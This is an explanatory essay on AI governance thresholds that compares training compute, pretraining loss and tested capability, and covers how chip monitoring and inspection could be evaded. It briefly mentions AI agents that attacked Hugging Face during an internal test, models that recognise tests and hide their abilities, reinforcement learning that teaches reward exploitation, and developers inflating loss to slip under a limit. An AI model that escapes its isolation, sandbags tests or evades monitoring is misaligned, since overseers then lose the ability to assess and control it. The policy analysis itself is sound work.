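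Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. Reasoning models got much better without a matching rise in pretraining compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP. But her objections don't provide another number that a developer can know in advance and an outsider can check. The EU's law also addresses part of the problem by letting the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve and apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant them.

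### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given capability. The "performance effect" is that developers with the most compute can use the same better methods to reach capabilities that nobody had before.

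Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, so a government sets its threshold there. Efficiency then triples every year. The table assumes, as earlier, that 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second costs $2 an hour. It also assumes that a large developer keeps using 10²⁶ FLOP for each training run.

| Years later | Compute the ability needs (FLOP) | Cost of that compute | Large developer's effective compute (FLOP) |
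|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |

Within a year, a developer can train a model with the dangerous ability using a third of the threshold compute, so the rule no longer covers that model. After four years, training one costs less than many houses in San Francisco. Meanwhile, the large developer's effective compute has grown to 81 times what it was without the purchase of any new chips, yet its latest model falls on the same side of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the one it trained four years earlier.

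Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 25 months of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year, 15 months if it grows sixfold and under seven months if it grows 60-fold. The 60-fold estimate, which is for catch-up progress, is the most relevant here because the developers who fall below a threshold are mostly copying what a larger company has done.

Pilz, Heim and Brown drew a hopeful conclusion from the performance effect. If the best-funded developers usually find dangerous abilities first, governments can watch those few companies closely and prepare defences before others catch up. How much time governments have depends on how far behind the other developers are. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best public closed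 models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

A few months is enough to fix some known software flaws but not to replace the computers in every hospital. The lag is also measured from the closed models' public release, so defenders would have more time if companies warned them about a dangerous ability before then. Once somebody publishes the weights, a threshold on training does little to contain the ability, because a criminal group can download the model without training anything.

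### McCandlish's case for 10²⁵

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The company's own figures support a lower threshold than the one in California's SB 53. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could advance the frontier and still not count as a frontier model under SB 53. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that law's threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one.

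David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a proposed 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the cutoff would burden small companies and independent developers, while large companies could easily absorb the expense. He pointed out that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models.

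That comparison looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure, since some frontier models used less than a tenth of 10²⁷ FLOP. Sacks's point about fixed costs is better. At the price above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which is affordable for a well-funded start-up that may not have a legal department. A revenue test like California's would exempt that start-up. But it would also exempt a small company with an unusually efficient method, and such companies become more likely as efficiency improves.

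McCandlish also said that a rule based on compute alone had missed the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked during a test inside OpenAI, and how well the company had isolated them mattered more than how much compute was used to train them. A lower compute threshold wouldn't have isolated them better, though it can determine which companies must have their isolation checked.

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model have a similar gap, because employees or agents could use a more capable model internally for months before the rules applied. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures, identifies three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

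### Could dangerous training move to unmonitored hardware?

A government that wanted to stop dangerous training altogether would need to know where the chips are. Barnett, of MIRI, describes a regime for doing this in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that could undermine the threshold, and inspect one another.

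Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build another model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model that looks harmless but is very good at AI research would qualify, because it could help to build a dangerous one.

He concentrates on training because containing a finished model is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A company that deleted its model might be unable to prove to a rival country that no copy was left.

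Better efficiency undermines the regime. The threshold has to fall because models trained with less compute become dangerous, and eventually people can train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. With the chips assumed above, a cluster of 5,000 would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about two months.

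Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably fail once a single consumer graphics chip was enough. A gaming chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, roughly a 32,000th of 10²⁶. Efficiency gains would close that gap in a little over nine years at threefold a year, or in two and a half years at 60-fold a year. Both estimates are probably too short, because many of the best methods have helped large training runs much more than small ones, and a single chip may not have enough memory for the model. But they suggest the monitoring might stop working within the lifetime of a treaty.

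Developers could also split a large training run among many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic that such a run produces. If those measures failed, smaller clusters would need monitoring too, which would make inspection more intrusive.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check one another's compliance. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a few factories make nearly all the chips and distributed training can spread one run across many sites. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras. The site would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun some of the work on computers that both countries trusted. The site would pass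 if the chip-hours left unexplained were too few for a banned training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and can account for 95% of their time. Over a year, the unexplained 5% could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a limit of 10²⁵. But if efficiency triples each year and the limit falls to match, the limit will be 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The same site would then fail unless it could account for more than 99% of its chip time. Better methods therefore make inspection harder even if nobody builds or hides another chip.

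Scher and Thiergart also favor physically restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. However, one isolated group could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. After nearly four years of threefold annual efficiency gains, that would achieve what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

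The paper concludes that verifying many agreements is probably feasible if political will is strong. Most of the methods it describes still needed years of development, but physical inspections could begin at once, and interviews and whistleblower protections have long been used in other fields.

Anthropic's disclosure made some readers less hopeful. The original post in backslashN's discussion describes Plan A, a proposal to make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may be able to exploit those algorithms soon, or already. A commenter adds that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

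Vladimir Nesov replies there that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since then cut the requirement to a third, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. The correction is reasonable, but the requirement would soon fall further if efficiency keeps tripling.

An agreement could try to slow efficiency gains directly. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, perhaps enforced through regular interviews with the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a published method. Interviews would also become much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

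### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 would limit how low pretraining loss can go. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when developers add compute. He thinks of a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and he believes most surprising new abilities come from progress in compression.

Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the same information in another form:

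perplexity = e^loss

Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". At a loss of 0.90, the model typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 41% (e^−0.90). At 0.69, that rises to about 50%.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's aims to work less well, and models to recognise tests more often. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They wouldn't cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning, and would then set the next limit. Companies can exceed the EU's and California's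 compute thresholds if they meet certain duties, but under this proposal development would stop at the limit until safety research reached the milestone.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who sees an advantage in limiting loss rather than compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would miss. In the earlier table, for instance, the large developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP every year, so a compute rule would treat all its models alike, even though their loss would keep falling until it reached a limit set on loss.

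The main weakness of a loss limit such as 0.70 is that nobody knows which abilities correspond to it. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company that stopped at the limit could already have a dangerous model, or could have held back a harmless one. Compute thresholds have the same problem, but they are usually used to select models for testing, which requires less precision than deciding when to stop.

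### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the model losses that OpenAI published alongside the proposal. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, the loss would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate it would take about seven weeks, which leaves very little time to agree on a limit, let alone invent a new way of monitoring AI.

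The change may be less alarming than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had been saving and used the larger clusters it already had. The rate should slow once it has caught up. The timing fits this explanation, and there are too few models after the break to rule it out.

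Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI has acknowledged that it set aside a small amount of code for the test. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the change, but notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

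Whether a limit on loss constrains a company depends on which part of its training is improving. Such a limit would have barely slowed OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025, when its models went from answering questions to winning gold medals in mathematics. Since early 2026, it might have slowed the company considerably.

General measures of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a much better loss may not gain as much as expected when it reasons at length. Techkoll reported the hypothesis in Swedish in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If it is right, a model's capability can be higher or lower than expected from its loss.

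### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists three drawbacks he sees to using loss as a limit: it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the number by choosing a different training or test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

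The figures for OpenAI's models make the first drawback clear. The scores come from Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If the companies had agreed on a limit of 0.90, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable.

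A limit on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, when loss was held constant, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. If it holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

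Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap would also move people and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which they had less reason to do in the period he measured. Progress might then continue at well over half its old speed. It would also come from reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to teach a model to exploit a flawed reward, so Kaplan's worry about pushing companies toward it seems justified.

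He proposes combining several measures instead. According to oaoage, these would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They measure the actual dangers more directly than loss does, but they are harder to turn into a limit. This is because each needs tests that developers must keep replacing as models improve, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

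### Comparing companies and gaming the number

A shared limit would need a figure that means the same thing at every company. The published losses don't, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. oaoage notes that outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall, but not their heights.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 900 nats on the same page. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second is inside Pachocki's window, even though that model predicts the page no better.

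Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that this wouldn't be hard to do. The companies would still need a common set of text that represents the abilities that matter. The text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. An independent body could hold the text and run the test, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

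A capability limit would give companies a reason to make their models score worse on a test, whereas they usually game tests to score better. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. For example, if a developer moved 3% of the model's probability from its real predictions to random tokens, the loss would rise by −ln(0.97), or about 0.03, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The model's first choice for each token would usually stay the same, and the developer could remove the noise before using the model.

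Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Both points can be right, since an honest company has little reason to make its pretraining worse, and an inspector with access to the model could look for crude tricks like added noise. If a company won't give inspectors that access, they have little reason to trust the loss it reports. Compute is easier to check in that case, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without access to the model.

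| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know it before training? | yes, closely | roughly, from smaller runs | poorly |
| What does an outsider need to check it? | chip counts and records | the model and shared secret text | the model and a large testing budget |
| Does it register better pretraining methods? | no | yes | yes |
| Does it register reinforcement learning? | only the compute used | no | yes |

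Compute limits are better for deciding, before training, which developers must allow inspections and run tests, while tested capability is better for deciding whether a developer may continue or release a model. The compute threshold needs to be low enough to allow for a few years of better methods, and it needs regular revision. Loss could provide an early warning between the compute check and the capability tests, since it is available before reinforcement learning begins and would reveal a jump in efficiency that the compute figure does not show.

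Another of Stein-Perlman's objections applies to any limit on finished models, however well a regulator measures them. Companies could keep finding better methods while they waited at the limit. If efficiency tripled each year during a two-year pause, they would restart with nine times the effective compute on the same chips. A country that stole the methods could also use them at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute companies can use, which would slow their experiments as well as their training runs.

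Such a cap would slow the search for better methods without stopping it. Under the formula Tadepalli used, halving research compute would slow progress in methods to about 73% of its former speed, and cutting it to a tenth would slow progress to about 35%. If AI systems made each experiment more informative, the slowdown might not last.
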